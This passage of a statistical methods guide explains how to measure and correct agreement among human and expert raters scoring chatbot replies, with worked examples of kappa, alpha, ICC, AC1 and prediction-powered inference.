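Po is the percent agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. To find Pe, researchers multiply A's share of scores at each level by B's share at that level and add the products. A used the four levels 2, 3, 3 and 2 times, and B used them 1, 3, 3 and 3 times. Pe is therefore (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.26, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.59.

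Kappa treats a 2 against a 3 as no better than a 0 against a 3. On a scale with ordered levels, that is too harsh, and all three disagreements here are only one level apart. Weighted kappa takes the size of each disagreement into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Quadratic weights square each difference, so a disagreement of one level counts as 1, two levels as 4 and three levels as 9. The three one-level differences give an observed average of 3 / 10 = 0.30. The expected average is the mean squared difference across all 100 pairings of A's ten scores with B's ten, which is 2.10. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.30 / 2.10 = 0.86.

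Linear weights count the differences as 1, 2 and 3 without squaring them. For A and B, they give a weighted kappa of 0.74. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for testing question-answering systems, uses linear weights for a three-point scale of relevance. A published weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies the weights.

Both kinds of weight treat the step from 0 to 1 like any other step, although it separates replies that don't reframe at all from those that do. An ordinary kappa for the presence question is therefore worth calculating too. A and B agree about presence on nine replies out of ten, with a kappa of 0.62.

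### More raters, missing ratings and averages

Most studies have more than two raters, and not everyone rates every reply. Krippendorff's alpha can handle both situations. It has the same form as weighted kappa:

alpha = 1 − (Do / De)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the average disagreement between scores of the same reply and De is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole set. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each of the two raters gives each score, while alpha pools everyone's scores.

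To find the distance between two levels in the ordinal version of alpha, researchers count the ratings at those levels and at any level between them, subtract half the number of ratings at the two levels, and square the result. The 20 scores in the example include three 0s, six 1s, six 2s and five 3s. The distance from 0 to 1 is (9 − 4.5)² = 20.25, and the distance from 1 to 2 is (12 − 6)² = 36. Do is 8.65 and De is 65.05, so alpha is 0.87.

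The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats levels as numbers and splits the variation in scores into parts:

ICC for one rater = Vt / (Vt + Vr + Ve)

Vt is the variance that comes from real differences between texts, Vr is the variance that comes from some raters being stricter than others, and Ve is the remaining variance. For A and B, these are 1.00, 0.03 and 0.12, which gives an ICC of 0.87 for a single rater. If the study will use the average of k raters, researchers divide Vr and Ve by k. The average of A and B has an ICC of 0.93.

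If only the order of the replies matters, researchers can leave out Vr to get a "consistency" ICC. Here it is 0.90, higher than the ordinary ICC of 0.87 because B is slightly more generous, averaging 1.8 against A's 1.5. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both versions, since a consistency ICC above the ordinary one shows a systematic difference between raters. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) reports the same gap for ratings of generated text.

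When each text has a different set of raters, researchers need a "one-way" ICC because they can't separate differences in rater strictness from leftover error. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* used it because no rater heard every recording. The ICC was 0.75 for one rater and 0.99 for the average of many.

| Measure | Design it fits |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any design, reported beside another measure |
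| Cohen's kappa | Two raters and unordered labels, or a yes-or-no question |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters and ordered levels |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | Two or more raters and ordered levels, even with missing ratings |
| ICC for one rater | Two or more raters, levels treated as numbers, single ratings used in the analysis |
| ICC for an average | The same, with averages used in the analysis |

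### When nearly every reply scores 0

The next ten replies come from a chatbot that hardly ever reframes.

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rater B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The raters again match on seven replies and differ by one level on three, yet weighted kappa falls from 0.86 to −0.15. The observed disagreement is still 0.30, but the expected disagreement has dropped from 2.10 to 0.26 because two scores picked at random from this set are usually both 0. The raters therefore disagree slightly more than they would by chance.

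Real studies produce such figures too. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators assessed a system that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments. On one criterion they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and were never more than a point apart, but weighted kappa was −0.11. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two raters who agreed on 13 of 14 models. Kappa is always 0 when one rater gives every item the same score and the other doesn't, however often they match. (The paper also gives 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed every time. The formula can't produce that, since perfect agreement gives either 1 or, if all the scores are identical, 0 divided by 0.)

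Gwet's AC1 estimates chance differently. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) sets out the formula, which has the same form as kappa but uses this chance term:

Pe = (sum of p × (1 − p) over all levels) / (number of levels − 1)

Here p is the proportion of both raters' scores that fall at a given level. In the example, p is 0.85 for level 0 and 0.15 for level 1, so Pe is (0.1275 + 0.1275) / 3 = 0.085. AC1 is (0.70 − 0.085) / (1 − 0.085) = 0.67.

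AC2 extends AC1 to ordered levels by giving partial credit when raters choose close but different levels. *PrivDev* (2026) uses quadratic weights, which give a one-level difference on a scale from 0 to 3 1 − (1/3)² = 0.89 of full credit. AC2 for these ten replies is 0.96.

Researchers disagree about which figure to trust. *From Judgments to Issues* considers AC2 the more accurate measure of its annotators' agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found the same pattern among language models used as raters but concluded nearly the opposite, that high raw agreement can greatly overstate consistency. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes "chance" agreement. Each coefficient derives it from assumptions about how raters would behave if they had nothing to agree about.

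Here, an AC2 of 0.96 overstates the raters' agreement. Both raters scored reframing as rare, but A found it only in reply 10 and B only in replies 8 and 9, so the scores give no evidence that they can recognise the same reframe. Yet AC2 was lower, at 0.89, for the earlier ten replies, where both raters found reframing in the same eight. AC1 also depends on levels that nobody used. If the scale had run only from 0 to 1, the same scores would have given 0.60.

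A negative weighted kappa could also mislead someone who took it to mean that the raters always disagree. When scores bunch together, researchers should report exact agreement, weighted kappa and AC2 together, along with how often each rater used each level. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which studies social media posts about harm from AI, similarly reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1 together. The counts of positive cases are especially useful here because at least one rater found reframing in three replies, but the two raters never found it in the same reply.

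It also helps to report the average difference between raters' scores alongside alpha. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), alpha was −0.04 for ratings of how coherently a model justified its verdict, but annotators' scores differed by only 0.46 points on average on a 0–10 scale. The paper concludes that the practical disagreement was small, which is fair if the scores are meant to show that all the justifications are good. But if the justifications differ in quality by only about half a point, the annotators can't tell which is better.

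Researchers can also have raters score a separate set of replies with about equal numbers at all four levels. This tests whether raters can tell the levels apart, which a set of nearly all 0s can't do. Researchers should report the agreement coefficient for this set separately, because its mix of replies differs from the main study's.

### What the disagreements look like

A table of one rater's scores against another's often shows why they disagree, which a coefficient doesn't. In the invented data below, rater A gives each score from 0 to 3 to ten replies. Each cell lists how many of those ten replies rater B scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, for three different versions of B.

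| A's score | B is stricter | B confuses 1 and 2 | B often scores warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 1, 3 |
| 1 | 3, 7, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 1, 8, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 3, 7, 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0, 1, 9, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 4, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 3, 0, 0, 7 |
| Exact agreement | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

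Exact agreement and kappa are identical in all three columns. When B is a strict rater, B never scores a reply higher than A does but puts the replies in nearly the same order, so more practice with the boundaries between scores or a statistical correction may be enough.

When B confuses adjacent levels, the disagreements all fall on both sides of one boundary. Here B can't tell a hint from a specific view but has no trouble with 0s and 3s. The guideline probably needs a clearer rule or another anchor example at that boundary. The raters in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* had this problem between levels 2 and 3 of one criterion. Their weighted kappa was 0.91, and they settled the boundary before continuing.

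Scores in opposite corners of the table are more serious. If B gives a 3 to replies that A scores 0, and a 0 to replies that A scores 3, the two are probably judging different things. The researchers should read those six replies. If the ones A scored 3 are warm and the ones A scored 0 are curt, B needs retraining, and B's earlier ratings shouldn't count. Because the table can't show which rater is right, researchers should also compare each rater with the others and with the reference ratings.

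Annotators sometimes disagree mainly about whether something is present. In the mental health stigma study, Baes and colleagues found an AC1 of only 0.40 for whether a text expressed stigma. Among the few texts in which every annotator saw stigma, AC1 was 0.82 for its broad type and 0.89 for finer distinctions. A single coefficient for the whole task would not have shown where the annotators needed help.

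### Before discussion and for each criterion

Agreement is evidence about a guideline only if the raters scored independently. Raters who discuss their scores until they match will have an agreement coefficient of 1 however good or bad the guideline is, so researchers must save the scores from before any discussion and calculate the coefficient from those.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey whose annotators coded research papers, shows how agreement between independent raters can be confused with consensus. On its main question, annotators agreed 89.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87, before a third person settled the differences. Fifteen free-text fields have a kappa of 1.00, but the survey notes that this is not an independent estimate of reliability, because annotators filled in those fields by consensus.

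Each criterion also needs its own coefficient, because an average can hide low agreement on one of them. Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, recalculated agreement for an older dataset in which people had rated simplified versions of difficult sentences. The ICC for one rater was 0.21 for preserving meaning, 0.15 for fluency and only 0.05 for simplicity, the quality the dataset was built to measure.

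Liu and colleagues then had three specialists use a clear rubric to give each of 80 new simplifications one overall score, and the ICC rose to 0.67. The rubric and the raters' expertise may both have helped. But the new simplifications came from four language models of very different sizes, so their quality probably varied widely. This alone can raise an ICC, because when Vt is larger, the same amount of rater error is a smaller share of the total. Researchers should therefore be careful about comparing ICCs from different sets of texts.

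### Confidence intervals and cut-offs

A coefficient from a few texts is a rough estimate. A and B matched on seven replies out of ten, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89% for their true rate of agreement. If they had matched on 70 out of 100, the interval would have been about 60% to 78%.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tracked how the interval for kappa changed as online workers scored more summaries from 1 to 10. After 20 summaries, it ran from −0.18 to 0.44, so the workers might have been agreeing no better than chance. After 40, it ran from 0.09 to 0.42. A pilot of 20 replies is therefore too small to establish that agreement is good, though it can expose a badly worded rule.

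Most coefficients have no simple formula for the interval, so researchers often use the bootstrap. With 90 replies, a computer draws 90 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some replies appear more than once and others not at all. The computer calculates the coefficient for this new set and repeats the process, typically 1,000 times, as *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) did for the kappas from its 80 test cases. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

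This version redraws only the replies, so it treats the raters as fixed. If the conclusion should hold for other raters as well, the computer has to redraw the raters too, keeping each person's ratings together. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters by simulating comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one, using real ratings of chatbot safety and toxic comments.

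A strict rater affects every reply they score, so 20 ratings from one person contain less information than 20 ratings from 20 people. With 5,000 safety ratings, a standard comparison gave a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) of 0.019 when the simulation treated ratings of different conversations as unrelated. The p-value rose to 0.045 when the simulation accounted for who gave each rating. For the comments, which people rated in batches of 20, accounting for the rater raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

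Many papers compare their coefficient with a cut-off. Klaus Krippendorff, after whom alpha is named, suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.67 and 0.80. *RECOM* (2026), for example, cites the 0.80 threshold when reporting alphas of 0.90 and 0.85 for three language models that rated answers to Reddit questions. These cut-offs are conventions, and no calculation shows that a study becomes trustworthy at 0.80. A sample of 90 replies is too small to distinguish an alpha of 0.79 from one of 0.81.

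Whether agreement is high enough also depends on which coefficient the researchers choose. The first ten scores from A and B give 0.59, 0.74, 0.86, 0.87 or 0.90, depending on the coefficient, so the same ratings fall below the 0.80 threshold with kappa and above it with quadratic weights. The labels for a given value vary too. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* and the Bangla speech study both attribute their cut-offs to Koo and Li's guide to the ICC, but an ICC of 0.65 is "moderate" in one and "good" in the other.

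How reliable ratings need to be depends on how the study will use them. Averages over hundreds of replies can reveal a large difference between two chatbots even if single ratings are unreliable. If someone will act on the score of an individual reply, even a reliability of 0.80 may be too low. To interpret an intraclass correlation (ICC), readers need to know whether it applies to one rater or to an average of several, whether it measures agreement or consistency, and whether every rater saw every text.

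### How many raters to average

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single rating:

Rk = k × R1 / (1 + (k − 1) × R1)

R1 is the ICC for one rater, and Rk is the ICC for the average of k raters. Rearranged, it gives the number of raters needed to reach a target:

k = Rk × (1 − R1) / (R1 × (1 − Rk))

In Chi and colleagues' study, the ICC for a single non-expert rater was 0.29 for soothing and 0.08 for endorsing the person's own account. Reaching a target ICC of 0.70 would take six raters for soothing (0.70 × 0.71 / (0.29 × 0.30) = 5.7) and 27 for endorsement (0.70 × 0.92 / (0.08 × 0.30) = 26.8).

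| Number of raters | Reliability if R1 is 0.29 | Reliability if R1 is 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 27 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

For 90 replies, six raters for soothing would give 540 ratings, and 27 for endorsement would give 2,430. An ICC as low as 0.08 is therefore usually a reason to improve the guideline or the training before hiring more raters. If better training raised the ICC to 0.20, ten raters would be enough.

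The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that additional raters will be like the existing ones and that their errors are independent. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested it on a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity of meaning. They repeated the study twice with new online workers, collecting 13 ratings per pair each time. Alpha between the two repeats was 0.57 when they used one rating per pair from each, and rose to 0.94 when they averaged all 13. Given only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted how alpha rose as more ratings were averaged.

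Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the ICC both for a single rater and for the average of all raters. For the original word pairs, it was 0.59 for one rater and 0.95 for the average of 13. The single-rater ICC measures how consistently people do the task, while the ICC for the average measures how stable the published averages are, so a paper that reports only the second can make a vague guideline look clear.

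Small errors in R1 have large effects on k. If the true ICC for endorsement were 0.05 instead of 0.08, the study would need 45 raters instead of 27. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests how creatively language models draw, allowed for this by using a pilot with 30 drawings to calculate both an estimate of R1 and a lower bound for it. A reliability of 0.75 for creativity would require about seven raters per drawing if the estimate were correct, but 12 if R1 were at the lower bound. The researchers chose 12.

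### What averaging cannot remove

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how well one panel's average ratings would match those of another panel from the same population. It doesn't account for errors that both panels would probably make, such as mistaking warmth for reframing.

Suppose the error in one person's rating has a variance of 0.80, of which 0.60 is specific to that rater and 0.20 is common to all raters. Averaging the ratings of six people reduces the individual part to 0.10 and the total to 0.30. With 27 raters, the total is 0.22, and adding more can never bring it below 0.20. The ICC does not separate errors that all raters make about the same reply from real differences between replies, so these errors increase Vt and raise the coefficient.

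Selecting raters who agree with one another doesn't ensure that their scores will match expert judgements. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 online workers and kept the 12 who passed a qualifying test and finished a long task. These 12 agreed with one another better than three researchers did on the same task, but on a later task their scores matched expert judgements less well than Zhang and colleagues had hoped.

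### More raters or more replies

Researchers with money for 540 ratings could have six people rate each of 90 replies or one person rate each of 540. Two groups of researchers seem to give opposite advice.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators, who marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 translation systems. They drew many smaller studies at random from these ratings and checked how often significant differences between systems in one study reappeared in another. Rating each text once gave more repeatable rankings than rating half as many texts twice.

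In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used datasets of offensive and toxic comments to simulate comparisons between two models. When they measured how far each model's average score for a text was from the human average, fewer texts with more ratings each worked better, sometimes with as many as 100 ratings per text. Even with 1,000 texts, they needed at least 25 ratings per text for a significant result. When they instead counted the texts on which one model came closer than the other, more texts worked better.

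The studies reached different conclusions mainly because the researchers had different aims. Riley and colleagues wanted to know which system was better overall, and errors in rating single texts largely cancel out over many texts. The average correlation (Kendall's tau) between two translators' rankings of the systems was only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese on a single document, but 0.69 and 0.85 over all the documents they shared. Homan and colleagues needed an accurate average for each text. Their simulations also included as many responses per text from each model as there were human ratings, whereas a reframing study may have only one reply per chatbot to each message.

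In a reframing study that compares chatbots, adding replies usually helps more than adding ratings per reply. If the ICC for one rater is 0.29 and rating errors are independent, the standard error of a chatbot's average (its typical distance from the true value) is 0.067 standard deviations with 90 replies and six ratings each, and 0.043 with 540 replies and one rating each. But one rating per reply is far too few if each reply needs a dependable score, for instance to check a language model's scores against it.

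With only one rating per reply, researchers can't measure agreement or discover that a rater has misunderstood the criterion. A sensible compromise is to have every rater score the same set of perhaps 40 replies and to divide the rest among them. Riley and colleagues also recommend giving raters equal shares of the work and having the same person rate every system's output for a given input. In the reframing study, one rater would score both chatbots' replies to the same message, so a strict rater would lower both chatbots' scores.

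The number of replies needed depends on how much they vary. *An Empirical Study on the Number of Items in Human Evaluation* (González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues, 2024) found no general rule, and traces the popular minimum of 30 to a time when people did such calculations by hand. It suggests taking repeated random samples of different sizes from a fully rated set to see at what size the conclusion stops changing. A reframing study can do this with its pilot ratings if the pilot includes replies from both chatbots.

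### Combining several ratings into one score

Most researchers use the mean rating. It keeps small differences, since an average of 1.4 suggests a little more reframing than 1.2. But it assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, and one careless rater can shift it. The median, the middle score when the ratings are in order, avoids both problems but loses detail.

Neither the mean nor the median represents a split panel well. If five raters give a reply 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3, the mean is 1.2 and the median is 0. The mean corresponds roughly to a hint of reframing, which no rater saw, and the median does not reflect the two raters who saw a full reframe. Researchers should keep the individual scores and look at such replies separately. They can also report the share of raters who answered "yes" to the presence question, here 40%.

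When raters differ in strictness, a reply's score depends partly on who rated it. A simple correction is to subtract each rater's average from their scores and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. Riley and colleagues recommend this only weakly, because it helped most in studies that had divided the work badly. It is unfair to a rater who happened to receive weaker replies, because it treats their low average as strictness. The corrected scores also no longer correspond to the rating levels, so a 0 no longer means that the reply contains no reframing.

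The many-facet Rasch model estimates strictness and the quality of the texts together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applied it separately to people and to language models that had rated summaries. For two neighbouring levels, the model states:

log(probability of the higher level / probability of the lower level) = quality of the text − strictness of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − height of the step

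Suppose a reply has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0 and the step from level 1 to level 2 has a height of 0.5. If a rater's strictness is 0, the right-hand side is 0.5, and the rater will choose 2 over 1 in about 62% of cases. If the strictness is 1, the right-hand side is −0.5, and the percentage falls to about 38%. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, which lets the researchers remove the effect of strictness before comparing the replies' estimated quality.

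This works only if the raters rate some of the same replies. If A rates only one chatbot and B only the other, no model can distinguish a strict rater from a weak chatbot. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to ratings of hate speech, adds that researchers have to check whether the data fit the model. One useful check is whether the steps are in order. If the step from 1 to 2 is lower than the step from 0 to 1, raters usually have no clear use for level 1, and its definition may need work.

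The usual versions of the model also assume that a rater's strictness stays constant. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), they don't account for the order in which raters see the texts, or for raters who are strict about some texts and lenient about others. The assumption fails when a rater's strictness drifts, or when a rater scores warmth instead of reframing and so is too generous to warm replies and too strict with curt ones.

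The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, allows for more kinds of error. For each rater, it estimates a table of the probability of each score at each true level, so it can represent someone who often gives a 2 to replies that deserve a 1. Scores from such a rater are still useful because the errors are predictable. The calculation starts with an initial level for each reply, such as the most common score. It compares each rater's scores with these levels to fill in the tables, uses the tables to re-estimate the levels, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

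Estimating these tables requires a lot of data. With four levels, the model has to estimate 12 probabilities per rater, and 90 replies provide only about 22 per level even if the levels are equally common. A small study is usually better off using the mean and checking that the median leads to the same conclusion. The Rasch model has far fewer parameters to estimate and is worth trying when raters scored different but overlapping sets of replies.

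The Dawid-Skene model can also reinforce a mistake that most raters share. If three raters mistakenly score warmth and a fourth correctly scores reframing, the provisional levels will follow the three. The model will then attribute an unusual pattern of errors to the fourth rater and adjust that person's scores to fit the majority.

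## Using expert review to test whether the ratings are valid

No way of combining non-expert scores can remove a mistake that most of the raters share. Researchers need experts to score some of the same texts to find such a mistake. Suppose non-experts have rated 300 replies from each of two chatbots for reframing, and the researchers can afford expert ratings of 120 of these 600 replies.

### Choosing replies for the experts

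A random sample represents the study's replies fairly but may contain few examples of reframing. If only one in twenty replies reframes, a random sample of 120 will include about six that do, too few to show how often non-experts miss them. Researchers can choose part of the sample at random and then add replies from the rare and extreme groups, such as those likely to score 3. They can also add very warm replies to check whether raters mistook warmth for reframing.

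Endorsement was rarer than soothing or reframing, so Chi and colleagues used one language model's scores to pick replies from across the whole range of endorsement. This let them test agreement at low and high levels of endorsement, but they could not use the sample to estimate how common endorsement was.

Sending experts extra replies of one kind can distort the results. Suppose 100 replies contain reframing, and non-experts found it in 60 and missed it in 40. The researchers send the experts half of the replies that non-experts marked "yes" and a tenth of those they marked "no". The experts then see 30 of the replies where non-experts found reframing but only four of those where they missed it, so the non-experts' sensitivity appears to be 30 out of 34, or 88%. To correct this, the researchers count each "yes" reply twice and each "no" reply ten times, which gives the true figure of 60%.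 They can do this only if they recorded each reply's chance of selection. The corrected figure is still imprecise, because it depends on only four replies where non-experts missed the reframing.

A sample with many 0s and 3s also tends to raise kappa, so researchers should report agreement on the random part of the sample separately.

### Two or more experts, working blind

A single expert's mistakes can make good raters look inaccurate. Suppose 20% of replies contain reframing and an expert answers the presence question correctly 90% of the time. The expert will say "yes" to 26% of the replies, correctly for 18% and wrongly for 8%. Judged against this expert's answers, a flawless rater would seem to miss 8 of every 26 reframes, a sensitivity of 69%. If two such experts make independent errors, about 95% of the replies that both mark "yes" contain reframing.

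The experts should work separately, without knowing which chatbot wrote a reply or how the non-experts scored it. An expert who knows that five people gave a reply a 3 may look harder for a reframe, and the comparison would then partly measure the expert's willingness to agree with the group.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians judged five aspects of safety in 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and people who might be at risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was in it. The researchers checked agreement after every 30 conversations to catch drift. The reference rating was the one that at least two clinicians chose. All three agreed on 74.7% of the 450 judgements, and two agreed on all but one of the rest.

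If there are only two experts, a third can settle their disagreements. Researchers should keep the original scores and calculate the results with and without the disputed replies. Dropping these replies leaves the easier cases and probably makes the non-experts look better than they are.

Experts also need the guideline and some practice. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists checked a language model's answers to questions about papers they had written. They readily noticed incorrect and incomplete answers, but a structured list of 20 kinds of error seemed to help them find subtler problems, such as faulty citations. Similarly, a counsellor may overlook a brief reframe in a long reply unless the guideline says that even a hint of one counts.

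### What to calculate

Researchers should compare the reference ratings with the same kind of non-expert score that the main analysis uses. If the analysis uses the majority vote of three raters, for example, researchers should measure the sensitivity of that vote rather than of a single rater.

Weighted kappa summarises how well the scores match. The average difference (non-expert score minus reference rating) shows whether non-experts are too generous or too strict. This difference is worth calculating separately for each chatbot, because an average of +0.4 could mean +0.4 for both, or +0.8 for the warmer one and 0 for the other. Sensitivity and specificity show how often non-experts miss the technique and how often they see it where it is absent.

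The last two measures need a yes-or-no answer, and the choice of cut-off can change them greatly. When Kumar and colleagues split a seven-point scale at different places, the F1 score for one comparison between an expert and non-experts ranged from 45 to 95 out of 100. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of "yes" answers that are correct.) For reframing, the presence question provides a natural cut-off between 0 and 1, and the researchers should commit to it before they see the results.

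The benchmark for non-experts is the agreement between experts, since non-experts can't be expected to agree with experts better than experts agree with each other. A fair comparison uses one expert at a time as the reference, because the average of two experts' ratings is easier to agree with than either expert's ratings alone. Researchers can measure how well the non-experts and expert B each agree with expert A, then swap the two experts and repeat.

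Each figure needs a confidence interval. The bootstrap works for kappa and the average difference, and the Wilson formula works for sensitivity and specificity because it suits proportions from small samples. The table shows the interval for a sensitivity of 60%.

| Replies with the technique | Found by non-experts | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 30 | 18 | 42% to 75% |
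| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 300 | 180 | 54% to 65% |

With 30 positive cases, the non-experts might be missing a quarter of the reframes or more than half of them.

### How rating errors shrink a difference

Non-experts' errors can change a study's conclusion even if the errors are the same for both chatbots. Suppose the raters have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.86, the figures that Chi and colleagues found for endorsement. The share of replies that the raters mark "yes" is:

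observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If chatbot A really reframes in 20% of its replies, the observed rate is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.14 = 0.23. If chatbot B reframes in 50%, the observed rate is 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.14 = 0.37. A true difference of 30 percentage points therefore shrinks to 14 in the ratings. The observed rate is slightly too high for A, where false alarms outnumber misses, and too low for B, where the reverse is true.

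When the error rates are the same for both chatbots, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.46 here. The right chatbot still comes out ahead on average, but random variation may hide a small real difference.

Collecting more non-expert ratings of the same kind would not correct the estimate, because it would only narrow the interval around the wrong value, about 14 points. With 300 replies from each chatbot, the 95% interval for the observed difference already runs from about 7 to 21 points, which excludes the true difference of 30.

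### Correcting the rates

Rearranging the equation gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as raters, and it works the same way for people:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For chatbot B, this is (0.37 + 0.86 − 1) / 0.46 = 0.50.

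A corrected rate is only as precise as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity behind it, so its interval has to include the uncertainty in both. If the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.75, an observed difference of 14 points could mean a true difference of 23 to 49. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs drawn from different reviews of a paper were similar, and included this uncertainty with a bootstrap. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers redrew the papers, the sensitivity (originally 61 out of 70) and the specificity (91 out of 94) before applying the formula.

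Sensitivity must also be measured for the same unit as the rate being corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on customer transactions with chatbots, measured sensitivity for patterns of error rather than for single turns of conversation, as the correction required, so it treated its corrected figures as rough illustrations. The 0.60 used here has a similar limitation, because Chi and colleagues counted each of three endorsing behaviours separately and their figure doesn't apply directly to the share of replies containing any endorsement.

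In one batch, the automated check in *Catching One in Five* flagged nothing, and the formula could not estimate how many errors the check had missed. The formula also fails when the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate. If raters with a specificity of 0.86, and so a false-alarm rate of 14%, mark only 10% of replies "yes", the corrected rate is negative.

The most serious limitation is the assumption that raters err in the same way on both systems. In the invented example below, chatbot A is plain and chatbot B is warm. Raters mistakenly see reframing in many of B's replies that only comfort the person.

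| | Chatbot A (plain) | Chatbot B (warm) | Which appears to reframe more |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 40% | A, by 10 points |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.75 | |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.70 | |
| Observed rate | 33% | 48% | B, by about 15 points |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 30% | 61% | B, by 31 points |
| Corrected with each chatbot's own error rates | 50% | 40% | A, by 10 points |

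The raw ratings favour the wrong chatbot, and correcting both chatbots with the same error rates doubles the mistake.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. A language model, Mistral Large, marked two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction shared by both models put it 33 points behind. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the marks barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

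Researchers should therefore estimate the error rates separately for each chatbot, even though this requires more expert ratings. Finding no significant difference between the error rates isn't enough to justify using the same rates for both chatbots. On mathematics questions, the interval for that difference included zero, but the correction based on shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically equal.

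### Combining a small expert sample with many non-expert ratings

A more flexible method is prediction-powered inference. Researchers start with the non-experts' average and adjust it by the average gap between experts and non-experts on a random sample. Suppose non-experts have rated 600 replies from 0 to 3, and experts have rated a random 60 of them. On those 60, the experts average 1.10 and the non-experts 1.50, a gap of 0.40. On the other 540, the non-experts average 1.60, so the estimated expert average is 1.60 − 0.40 = 1.20.

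The general formula, as set out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), includes a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × (non-expert average on replies without expert ratings) + average of (expert rating − λ × non-expert rating) on replies with expert ratings

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, while λ = 0 uses only the expert ratings. Software sets λ to make the interval as narrow as possible, so poor non-expert ratings get little weight. The estimate is correct on average even if the non-experts are badly biased, because the bias is measured on the random sample.

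The table uses the same two chatbots as before, with true rates of 20% and 50%. Each chatbot has 300 non-expert ratings, and there are 120 expert ratings in total. The correction formula uses expert ratings of 30 replies with reframing and 90 without. The last two methods use expert ratings of 60 random replies from each chatbot. The intervals are approximate and assume that the raters make the same errors on both chatbots.

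| Method | Sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.86 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert ratings, uncorrected | 14 points (7 to 21) | 27 points (20 to 34) |
| Correction formula | 30 points (10 to 50) | 30 points (21 to 39) |
| Expert ratings alone | 30 points (14 to 46) | 30 points (14 to 46) |
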